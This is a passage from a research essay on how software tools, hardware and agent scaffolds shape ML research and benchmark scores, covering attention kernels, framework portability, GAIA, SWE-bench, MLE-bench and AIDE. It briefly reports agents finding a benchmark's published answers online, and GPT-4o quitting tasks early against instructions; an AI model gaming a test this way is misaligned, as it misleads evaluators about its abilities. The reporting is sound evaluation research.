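On an A100, a 2020 GPU, the PyTorch team measured FlexAttention at 90% of FlashAttention-2's speed in the forward pass and 85% in the backward pass. Across the variants that FlashAttention-2 supported, Dong and colleagues measured FlexAttention at 0.68 to 1.43 times its speed. For variants that FlashAttention-2 lacked, FlexAttention was 5.5 to 8 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention with a stored table. Researchers testing those variants had therefore been working at less than a fifth of the speed that a suitable kernel could provide.

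The effect on a whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the work. If attention takes a share a of the running time with a good kernel, and an unsupported variant makes it s times slower, the total time is multiplied by:

1 + a × (s − 1)

With a = 20% and s = 8, a training run takes 2.4 times as long. A determined researcher could still run the experiments, but a fixed budget would cover fewer than half as many. The new variant would then get less tuning than the standard one and could lose a comparison for that reason alone.

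Dong and colleagues measured gains on whole models too. Replacing PyTorch's standard attention with FlexAttention made training up to 2.4 times as fast, in a set-up that packed several documents into one long sequence. A model with 8 billion parameters generated text 1.2 to 2 times as fast, with the biggest gains on long texts. A model with 70 billion parameters generated text 0.99 to 1.66 times as fast.

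PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that dozens of papers cite FlexAttention and over a thousand code repositories use it. These figures show that people wanted the tool, but not how many used it to try something new, since it also has routine uses such as packing documents together to speed up training.

### New chips, and ideas that still do not fit

FlexAttention was slightly slower than the best handwritten kernels at release and later fell further behind. It first ran at roughly 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed and later at about 60%, although both had become faster. The gap between FlexAttention and the best handwritten kernels grew much wider on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These chips need a precisely timed schedule in which some parts of the kernel fetch data while others calculate, and FlexAttention's code generator could not produce one. FlashAttention-3 did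 not run on Blackwell because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it relied on.

The PyTorch team describes a pattern in which researchers find a promising attention variant with FlexAttention, then reach its limits when speed becomes critical and need an expert to rewrite the variant. The toolkit made ideas easier to try, but it didn't make them equally easy to use at scale.

PyTorch's developers responded in 2026 by helping to build the two extension points into the FlashAttention-4 kernel. Existing FlexAttention code can switch to this kernel with a change to one setting, and then runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as before on tasks limited by computing speed.

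The new version works only on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Variants in which the model learns its own adjustments to the scores, such as a bonus for each pair of positions, still have to be trained with the older, slower version. Even the ordinary mask that hides later tokens runs more slowly through FlexAttention than through FlashAttention-4's built-in option. PyTorch recovered some of the lost speed by ordering the work to suit this mask, but a general tool cannot do that for a pattern nobody has seen before.

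Other variants do not fit FlexAttention's formula, because it only allows changes to the scores before a single softmax. Differential attention, for instance, computes attention twice and subtracts a fraction of one result from the other. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, uses a form of attention with an extra dimension that doesn't fit either.

Flashlight, an extension to PyTorch's compiler, looks for ways to fuse the operations in ordinary PyTorch code without relying on a template. It treats matrix multiplication as a loop that adds up products, so the compiler can combine it with the steps around it. It also recognises when two loops that depend on each other can be merged, as in the running softmax, by using the rule exp(a − b) = exp(a) / exp(b). A researcher can therefore write differential attention in the obvious way and get a fused kernel without having to know about kernel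 fusion.

You et al. found that Flashlight ran AlphaFold's attention step at least five times as fast as PyTorch's usual compiler did. The whole model ran only 6% to 9% faster, which suggests that attention took roughly a tenth of its running time. For the changes to attention scores that FlexAttention supports, Flashlight was usually about as fast as FlexAttention or faster, reaching up to 1.48 times its speed. With masks, Flashlight's kernel was slower than FlexAttention's because it does not skip empty blocks, although it avoids the time FlexAttention spends preparing the masks.

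Flashlight's biggest gap is training. The paper tests it only for running finished models and leaves training to future work. Testing a new kind of attention usually requires training a model, so Flashlight does not yet help with the part of the test that takes the most compute.

Another restriction is that handwritten kernels often require queries and values to have the same length. *AttentionEngine* (2025) addresses this, and also generates kernels for an AMD chip and for recurrent forms of attention, which process a text in sequence.

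Within a few years, these tools undid part of the narrowing that FlashAttention caused. But they mostly help with ideas that resemble attention. A better attention kernel does little for someone who wants to replace attention with something unrelated, and it gives them a faster baseline to beat.

### Wider evidence of software and hardware lotteries

Hooker's main historical example is the neural network. By 1989, researchers had combined convolutional networks, which recognise images, with backpropagation, the usual training method, but deep networks were not widely accepted until after 2010. Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware, because ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly and GPUs became useful for them only in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task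 with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software for neural networks also arrived late. Hooker dates the first clearly suitable language to 1992, when Matlab added a neural network toolbox, and says a better set of tools followed in the 2000s. Researchers also lacked large datasets in those decades, so we can't tell from this history how much sooner neural networks would have succeeded with better tools. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

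*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) explains why the problem tends to reinforce itself. Compilers that rely on large, inflexible kernels do better on new chips. Those kernels encourage a programming style built around them, and programs in that style become the benchmarks that engineers optimise next.

One example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that together describe part of an object, including properties such as its angle. Capsules in one layer pass information to those in the next layer whose outputs match their predictions. The design was meant to handle rotated objects better and to represent how parts form a whole. Hooker recounts that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built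 mainly for matrix multiplication. Slow software clearly made capsules harder to test, but this doesn't show that faster capsules would have beaten ordinary networks, and Hooker leaves that question open.

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers who work on language. One told them that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Some strongly disliked Python but used it for most of their research because no other programming language had the same tools. Interviewees also suggested that popular software acts as hidden funding for projects that fit it, making other projects relatively more expensive.

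Gururaja and colleagues also counted mentions of frameworks in a large archive of language research. Mentions of each framework rose and then fell, and each new leader tended to peak higher than the last. As with the software packages on Kaggle, these counts are only a rough guide to the ideas people tried, and citations of individual models are a better one. In 2021, 46.7% of the archive's papers cited BERT, a language model that Google had released for others to adapt. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year, and the higher of them reached 27%.

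A paper can cite BERT without using it, and counts of tool names can include false matches, since Moses, for example, is both a translation toolkit and the name of some authors. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States. All had published at least three papers, so the interviews left out people who had given up because their ideas did not fit. Interviewees described a cycle in which researchers apply a new method everywhere, then look for its flaws and for alternatives when easy results run out. If that cycle continues, some of the concentration is temporary, though several interviewees thought the latest round had narrowed the field more than earlier ones.

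### Moving code between chips

A researcher whose idea runs badly on one chip might try another. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested how well this works. They took more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks, mixing the most popular with a random sample, and ran each framework's own tests on a GPU and a TPU. The table shows how many functions failed at least some of their tests:

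| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, while PyTorch added support for them later through a separate library. Even among PyTorch's 20 most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU, about the same as in the whole sample.

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU, while 91.8% of the JAX functions were faster there. A PyTorch user who wants to try a TPU may therefore have to rewrite their project in JAX, which may not be worthwhile if the project depends on other people's PyTorch code.

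The measured slowdowns are larger than a real project would see. Mince and colleagues timed short tests, and some of the worst results came from functions that finish almost instantly on a GPU. Sorting a small list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. A standard image operation that took 46 milliseconds on the GPU took 67 on the TPU. Part of the difference is probably start-up work, such as compiling the function, which would add little to a training run lasting days. The study also used PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, so its percentages do not describe current software. The failures matter more than the slowdowns, because one missing function can stop a whole program.

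### Random search and the customary baselines

Researchers can also overlook an idea that is easy to run if nobody includes it in comparisons. In the 2010s, a standard test of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, was to make simulated robots walk, run or hop. Most researchers used neural networks and compared them with other neural networks. Many believed that random search, one of the simplest methods, would need far more practice to do as well.

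Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht tested this belief in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). Their robots had no neural network. Each motor command was a weighted sum of sensor readings. To improve the weights, the program picked a random direction, changed the weights slightly one way and then the opposite way, and ran the robot with each version. If the two runs earned rewards r₊ and r₋, the update was:

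change in weights = step size × average of (r₊ − r₋) × direction

The average covers many random directions. With a few refinements, such as rescaling the sensor readings and ignoring the least useful directions, the method needed about as much practice as the leading neural-network methods and at most one-fifteenth as much computation as the fastest of them.

Because their method took so little computation, Mania, Guy and Recht could repeat their experiments with hundreds of different random starting points. Results varied widely between runs, so the usual handful of reported runs could easily rank methods in the wrong order. The customary baselines had hidden how well a simple method could do and how little some published differences meant.

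Researchers kept using neural networks after this result. Newer methods that train them, such as soft actor-critic, later scored higher on some of the same tasks, and neural networks can also learn from camera images, where a simple weighted sum would struggle. Random search did become easier to use as a baseline, because the add-on package for Stable-Baselines3 now includes it. Stable-Baselines3 is the successor to the library that entrants used in the 2020 video game contest. The result may reflect the tasks as much as the method. A task is a poor test of whether neural networks are necessary if a weighted sum of sensor readings is enough to make a simulated robot run.

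Fishman and Hancox-Li describe a similar case in computer vision. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, overtook convolutional networks on image benchmarks, partly because of engineering improvements that were not specific to transformers. When researchers added some of these improvements to an older convolutional design, it became competitive again on large image collections. The earlier comparisons had reflected differences in engineering as well as design.

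### What researchers gained from common frameworks

Shared frameworks have probably allowed many more experiments than they have prevented. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues recalled spending about 90% of their time reimplementing methods from other people's papers. Another said that new students used to need six months to get started and now need a few weeks. Some interviewees teach people with no background in computer science to build language applications. Most also thought shared tools had made results easier to reproduce. But a fault in a shared tool can spread widely. One interviewee had used popular scoring code that greatly inflated results because it made an unstated assumption about the data.

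Common tools also help ideas spread between fields. Fishman and Hancox-Li mostly criticize the convergence on transformers, but they accept that researchers can now read papers from other specialisms more easily and borrow their techniques. FlexAttention helps variety in this way, because people working on text, images and long documents can all use it.

Some ideas have been neglected even though software did not stand in their way. Fishman and Hancox-Li compare two features of biological neurons that artificial ones lack. Real neurons send signals only when their inputs change, which standard chips handle badly, and networks that imitate this have never become popular. Real neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs together. Imitating this second feature would often take a single line of code, but it has not caught on either. Researchers choose ideas partly by what they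 expect to work, so the first feature might have remained unpopular even on suitable chips.

This makes the total loss caused by the software lottery impossible to calculate from published work. Papers record the ideas people tried, and sometimes those they dropped, but rarely the ones they dismissed because the code would have taken too long. The release of a new tool offers a partial test. If missing kernels were holding ideas back, papers should have reported more kinds of attention after FlexAttention appeared in 2024, especially papers from small groups without GPU programmers. This increase in variety should also have been larger than the increase for parts of the network where the software did not change.

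## One model under several scaffolds on everyday assistant tasks

A scaffold's effect is easier to measure than a framework's because researchers can run one model on the same tasks under several scaffolds. Starace did this with GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general-purpose assistant.

GAIA questions have short answers that take several steps to find. Answering one requires finding the word just before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson song, given only the song's place among the singles from one of his albums. Others come with a spreadsheet or a PDF to read. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level (Level 1) and 86 from the middle one (Level 2).

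The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from strongest to weakest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model attempted every question three times under each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a software error. Starace published the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because its result is striking.

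### Three ways to organise the work

The baseline was ReAct, the default for GAIA in Inspect, a testing library from the UK AI Security Institute.

The second scaffold, Planner-Actor-Rater, gives the same model three roles:

1. The planner writes a short list of next steps. It has no tools and must not answer the question.
2. The actor follows the list, uses tools and submits an answer.
3. The rater decides whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If it rejects the answer, it gives a reason, and the planner revises the plan.

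The rater has no answer key, so the model is checking its own work.

In the third scaffold, planner-then-executor, the model first writes a detailed plan without using tools. It then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. No step reviews the answer or changes the plan.

### How far the scores moved

A fault in Anthropic's software ended some of the Claude runs early. The table gives accuracy on the Level 2 questions excluding those runs. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds when those runs count as wrong answers.

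| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner-Actor-Rater (%) | Planner-then-executor (%) | Gap (points) | Gap counting all runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model on the easier questions. Haiku's gap was more than twice that, as planner-then-executor cut its Level 1 accuracy from 46% to 23%.

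The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold was wrong. With the faulty runs excluded, the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus did shrink in that order on Level 1, from 25 points to 13 to 3, but on Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28. The data fit two explanations. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the question is hard. Opus also scored above 80% on the easy questions with every scaffold, which may have left little room for a gap. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had the smallest Level 2 gap, so a model's strength seems to be a poor predictor of how much it depends on the scaffold.

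The 6-point gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds may be due to chance. Starace counts it as borderline evidence of an effect because its confidence interval, 2 to 13 points, excludes zero. But a gap between best and worst can never be negative, so its interval will almost always exclude zero. When Starace compared the scaffolds two at a time, none of the differences for GPT-5.5 was clearly distinguishable from zero.

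Scaffolds also changed the cost of a correct answer. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on Level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, while Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20. Haiku has the lowest price per token of the five models, but in ReAct it cost more per correct answer than Opus ($0.83 versus $0.57).

### Why Opus has two figures

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software package did not recognise. The error appeared when a model tried to open certain web pages, and it often ended the run. It affected only the two planning scaffolds, probably because they used Anthropic's built-in web tools while ReAct used Inspect's browser.

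Opus made 258 Level 2 attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater. It answered 180 correctly, the fault ended 43, and the other 35 failed for other reasons. Its accuracy is therefore either:

180 / 258 = 69.8%, or 180 / (258 − 43) = 83.7%

ReAct lost no runs to the fault and scored 55.8%, so the gap is 14 points by the first calculation and 28 by the second.

The lower figure counts software failures as wrong answers. The higher figure is based on the assumption that the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which may be too generous. The fault arose when the model opened web pages, so it was probably less common on questions the model could answer from search results alone, and those may have been easier. The real gap is probably between the two figures.

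Starace reports a third analysis, limited to questions that every model completed at least once under every scaffold. It also gives 14 points, but it still counts the lost runs as wrong, so it doesn't independently support the lower figure. Comparing only first attempts would be cleaner, because the fault affected none of Opus's first attempts.

### The loop or the tools

ReAct gave the model a browser it had to operate page by page, but no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had an editor and a search tool. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of the scaffold with those of the tools.

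The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they can be compared fairly. On Level 2, Opus's scores with them differed by 1 to 4 points, depending on how one treats the lost runs. Almost all of Opus's gap therefore comes from the comparison with ReAct, and an awkward browser could explain it as well as the ReAct loop could. The gap is still a scaffold effect, because tools are part of a scaffold, but it does not show that planning helps. Running ReAct with the search tool would have separated the two possible causes.

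The same problem affects two of the study's other findings. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, but a browser needs separate calls to open a page and move around it. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct only for the Claude models. The search tool used each company's own search service where one was available, so this pattern could reflect the quality of Anthropic's search.

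The difference between Gemini and Haiku holds up best against these objections. With identical tools, Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Haiku scored 20 to 26 points lower. The fault didn't affect Gemini, and Haiku's drop is large whether or not the lost runs are counted. Haiku may have needed the rater to catch its mistakes, though Starace didn't test this. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing it on Gemini would have chosen badly for Haiku.

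Another limitation is that Starace planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but didn't, to save money. A model that reasons before acting may already do some of what a separate planning stage does, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use. Starace also left the setting out of the requests instead of switching it off, so any model that reasons by default may still have done so.

GAIA's answers for these questions are public, so models may have memorised some of them or found them online. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases on another assistant benchmark in which an agent found the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. A scaffold with a better search tool would also be better at finding leaked answers.

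This was one person's study of one benchmark, and the exact gaps may not carry over to other tasks. But it shows that a widely used default scaffold can far understate a leading model's score. Even if every lost run would have failed, Opus scored 14 points higher with a different scaffold (confidence interval 6 to 22).

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Scaffolds can change the order of a leaderboard when they affect some models more than others, as they did in Starace's Level 2 results. GPT-5.5 came first in ReAct, Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Any two scaffolds put 8 of the 10 possible pairs of models in the same order, and every disagreement was among those three leaders. The three were only a few points apart, so some of the swaps may be chance. If the lost runs count as failures, GPT-5.5 also leads in Planner-Actor-Rater.

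*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to contradict this by reporting that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. But it tests whether a few tasks can stand in for a whole benchmark, and it ranks agents, meaning combinations of a model and a scaffold.

For most of the benchmarks, Ndzomga set aside every agent that used one particular scaffold and selected tasks using the rest. The agents' results on those tasks then served to predict their scores and ranks on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual ranks had an average correlation of 0.92. The predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation in the actual scores. Another measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, was 0.80, which converts to the share of pairs in the correct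 order:

(τ + 1) / 2 = (0.80 + 1) / 2 = 90%

A leaderboard can save money, and still rank a new agent fairly well, by running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Ndzomga did not test whether models keep their order when all of them move to another scaffold. Agents on these leaderboards also range from weak to strong, and a ranking can get most pairs right while putting the top few in the wrong order.

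Kapoor and colleagues found a clearer reversal on a benchmark of web tasks. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a scaffold that automates a web browser, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds for coding

The best-known elicitation gap in coding comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025). The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Their scaffold had a command line, a Python environment and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages. With this scaffold, the model solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public entry known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

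The 29 points don't measure the effect of scaffold design alone. The higher score was the best of many public entries, and the leading scaffolds of the time typically used more computing and had special prompts for steps such as isolating the bug and writing tests. But the difference still matters for predicting progress. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones.

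Simple scaffolds may have caught up since then. According to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), SWE-bench has a leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold with only a command line. This makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show how they would do with more help. Liu and Han's comparison of mini-SWE-agent with two more elaborate scaffolds is better evidence that simple scaffolds have caught up, because switching scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as a rerun did.

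In earlier results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the project behind Kapoor and colleagues' paper, scaffolds written for particular benchmarks usually beat a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

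In a later result on CORE-Bench Hard, by contrast, a general scaffold beat the specialised one. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives that model 42% with the specialised scaffold and 33% with HAL's general one. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*, a general coding scaffold made by Anthropic, gives the same model 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that Nicholas Carlini, an outsider, told HAL's team about the better scaffold about a week after they published their own scores. The team checked his results and found an even larger improvement after fixing some grading errors by hand. They declared the benchmark solved in a notice on *CORE-Bench Hard*.

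This result suggests that a general scaffold can now beat a specialised one when the model suits it. It does not show that simpler scaffolds work better, because Claude Code is itself elaborate. The scaffold alone was not enough, since the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42% in Claude Code.

### Gaps that come from the grader

Some apparent scaffold effects are unrelated to how well the agent works. HAL also tested its general scaffold on TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. Across nine models, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark on the 41 tasks that involve the booking database.

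Yangze Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced this gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general scaffold often stopped after a closing message, which did not count as a formal ending. The grader therefore ran on only 51% of the general scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's, and the system recorded ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu graded these conversations by the benchmark's rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two scaffolds tied.

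Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, where the rule passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require changing a booking, accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard, but the old scores are still there.

Grading and scaffolding can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a data-collection test in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and assembled the final answer. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a fixed program with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. The test barely used either model, but a reader of the leaderboard could have concluded that the two were equally capable.

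### Safety scores

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds also change how safe a model appears. Six models answered questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored results.

ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce divides a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers.

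When map-reduce divided a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. The copies then answered it as an open question, and a final step had to turn their replies into one of the options. Gringras therefore asked the same questions in both formats in a separate experiment. Without options, scores were 4.8 points higher on a bias test and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy test, so the format could matter much more than adding ReAct did. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open ones.

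If open-ended questions produce higher scores, the missing answer options alone cannot explain why map-reduce lowered scores. The final step, which had to match open-ended replies to fixed options, may have caused part of the drop.

The averages across models also hide large, opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

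The small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are consistent with the GAIA results, because GAIA tasks require an agent to find information with tools, while a model can answer most of these safety questions immediately. The study also provides little evidence about agents that can send messages or delete files, since such agents can cause harm in ways a questionnaire does not test.

### What published papers leave out

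Readers can account for a scaffold or setting only if the paper reports it. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to search 112,303 records for studies that tested language models, and found 18,574. They could analyse the full text of 4,766. Of the 524 that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. Starace's study reports this, so readers can question how the setting affected the results.

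Many papers also test models that are already behind the strongest ones available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap for the best model tested in each of 12,668 papers, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

That figure depends on estimated test dates, because most papers did not report them. The researchers usually assumed that testing took place six months before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may take more care to test current models, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

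The effects of an old model, missing tools and a poor scaffold can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine shortcomings that each reduce a system's performance by 5%, leaving 63% (0.95⁹). The calculation assumes that each shortcoming has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. Haiku and Gemini responded in opposite ways to the same change of scaffold, so a real estimate would require testing the combinations.

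## Tests of AI research ability and the scaffolds they share

A language model that could do machine learning research by itself might speed up the development of its own successors. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) warns that more capable systems could then arrive before anyone had time to assess the risks or prepare safeguards, and suggests using its benchmark to measure autonomy under the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A low score on such a test is reassuring because it suggests the model can't yet do this work unaided, but a poor scaffold can also produce a low score. Many of these tests have used the same scaffold, AIDE.

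### How AIDE searches for a program

The company Weco AI released AIDE's code in April 2024. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, explain that instead of ReAct's single growing conversation, the scaffold keeps a tree in which each attempt is a complete Python program with a score. A fixed rule, rather than the model, chooses what to do next:

1. Draft: until the tree has enough starting programs, AIDE asks the model for a new one.
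2. Debug: if a program crashes, AIDE shows the model the error and asks for a repair, up to a set number of times.
3. Improve: otherwise, AIDE takes the best working program and asks the model for exactly one change, so that the new score shows what the change did.

The score measures how well the program predicts data it did not train on. When time runs out, AIDE submits the program with the highest score.

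This search is greedy. Suppose two drafts score 0.74 and 0.70. AIDE works on the first, and if a change lowers its score to 0.73, AIDE goes back to the 0.74 version and tries another. The second draft gets no further work, even if it could eventually have reached 0.90.

AIDE also needs a task with an automatic score, and it works best on short programs. The evaluation group METR ran it with OpenAI's o1-preview on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. On average, AIDE beat human experts within a six-hour limit, but the humans caught up when they had more time. Jiang and colleagues report that it did badly on large codebases and on improvements that took several steps. On one task, it tended to repeat small patches instead of finding a new strategy.

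### How AIDE became the standard

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle contests into a test for AI agents. An agent has 24 hours for each contest and earns a medal if its result would have won one on the original leaderboard. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, for example, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. Because Kaggle contestants often publish their code, the researchers compared each submission with up to 50 public programs to catch copying.

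They first ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose, while AIDE was designed for Kaggle contests.

| Scaffold | Valid submissions (%) | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9 | 8.7 |
| OpenHands | 52.0 | 4.4 |
| MLAB | 44.3 | 0.8 |

AIDE's lead may come as much from running longer as from its tree search. In the other two scaffolds, GPT-4o often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or it had generated 500 programs. MLAB also tended to fill the model's context by opening files thousands of lines long.

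Chan and colleagues then used AIDE to compare models. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of contests, GPT-4o in 8.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 in 3.0%. Moving GPT-4o from MLAB to AIDE raised its medal rate by 7.9 percentage points, almost as much as the 8.2 points gained by replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview. The researchers chose AIDE after testing scaffolds only with GPT-4o, so another scaffold might have suited the other three models better.

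Other researchers soon adopted AIDE. *InnoGym* (2025) used the same three scaffolds to test agents for innovation, *ReX-MLE* (2025) used AIDE as a baseline on medical imaging contests, and *SpecBench* (2026) used it to direct coding agents. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AIDE as the base of most later agents for machine learning engineering.

By 2026, tests run with AIDE may have missed much of what newer models could do. *MARS* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro won medals on 17.8% of MLE-bench tasks with AIDE, while the official leaderboard listed 40.0% for the same model with a scaffold called Leeroo. The two results come from different test environments, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap.

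### Which part of AIDE limited its scores

Later agents could replace AIDE's search strategy or its operators, the procedures that prompt a model to draft, debug or improve a program. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, tested these parts separately on the 22 easiest MLE-bench contests. They called their own agents AIRA.

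They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy search. Neither Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) nor an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and combines them, gave a clear advantage. Changing how much MCTS explored also made little difference.

They then wrote new operators, with prompts that call for simple ideas first and more complex ones later. When the model drafts a program, it receives summaries of the other drafts so that it can try something different. When it debugs one, it receives all the earlier repairs so that it does not repeatedly make and undo the same change. The prompts also encourage longer reasoning.

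| Search | Operators | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | AIDE's | 39.8 |
| Greedy | New | 45.5 |
| MCTS | New | 47.7 |

The operators were therefore the main limit. Replacing them raised the medal rate by 5.7 points, and switching to MCTS then added another 2.2. A researcher who tried MCTS only with AIDE's operators could have concluded that a better search method doesn't help.

The software and hardware around the scaffold may matter even more. In Meta's environment, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 45.9% of the contests, compared with 35.2% reported by Chan and colleagues. Toledo and colleagues credit their environment for the gain. Faster chips could explain part of the gain, though GPT-4o did about as well on MLE-bench without a graphics processor as with one.

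All these agents also chose their final program by its score on a limited sample of data, and that score is an imperfect guide to the hidden test. Choosing each agent's best program by its hidden test results would have raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 points. No real entrant could do this, but the increase shows that the agents often wrote a medal-winning program and submitted a different one.

### The ideas that a scaffold encourages

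AIDE also seems to narrow the ideas that a model proposes. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), by another team at Meta, compares the first five ideas from OpenAI's o3 in AIDE with those in the greedy version of AIRA. Two methods, boosted decision trees (which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules) and convolutional networks, made up 70% of the ideas in AIDE, while the four most common methods made up 68% in AIRA. Because both scaffolds used the same model and the same 22 contests, this is unusually direct evidence that a scaffold can cause homogenization.

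Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas that use method i. Two equally common methods give an entropy of 1, and four give 2. Across about 11,000 runs with six models, agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals. Some of this link reflects differences between the models, because the three strongest had more varied ideas and won more medals.

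The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they told some agents to propose similar ideas, and those agents won fewer medals. But the researchers also removed those agents' instruction to move from simple ideas to complex ones, which may partly explain the worse results.

### A scaffold that helped one model and hurt another

PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements. A language model checks each one, and the agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

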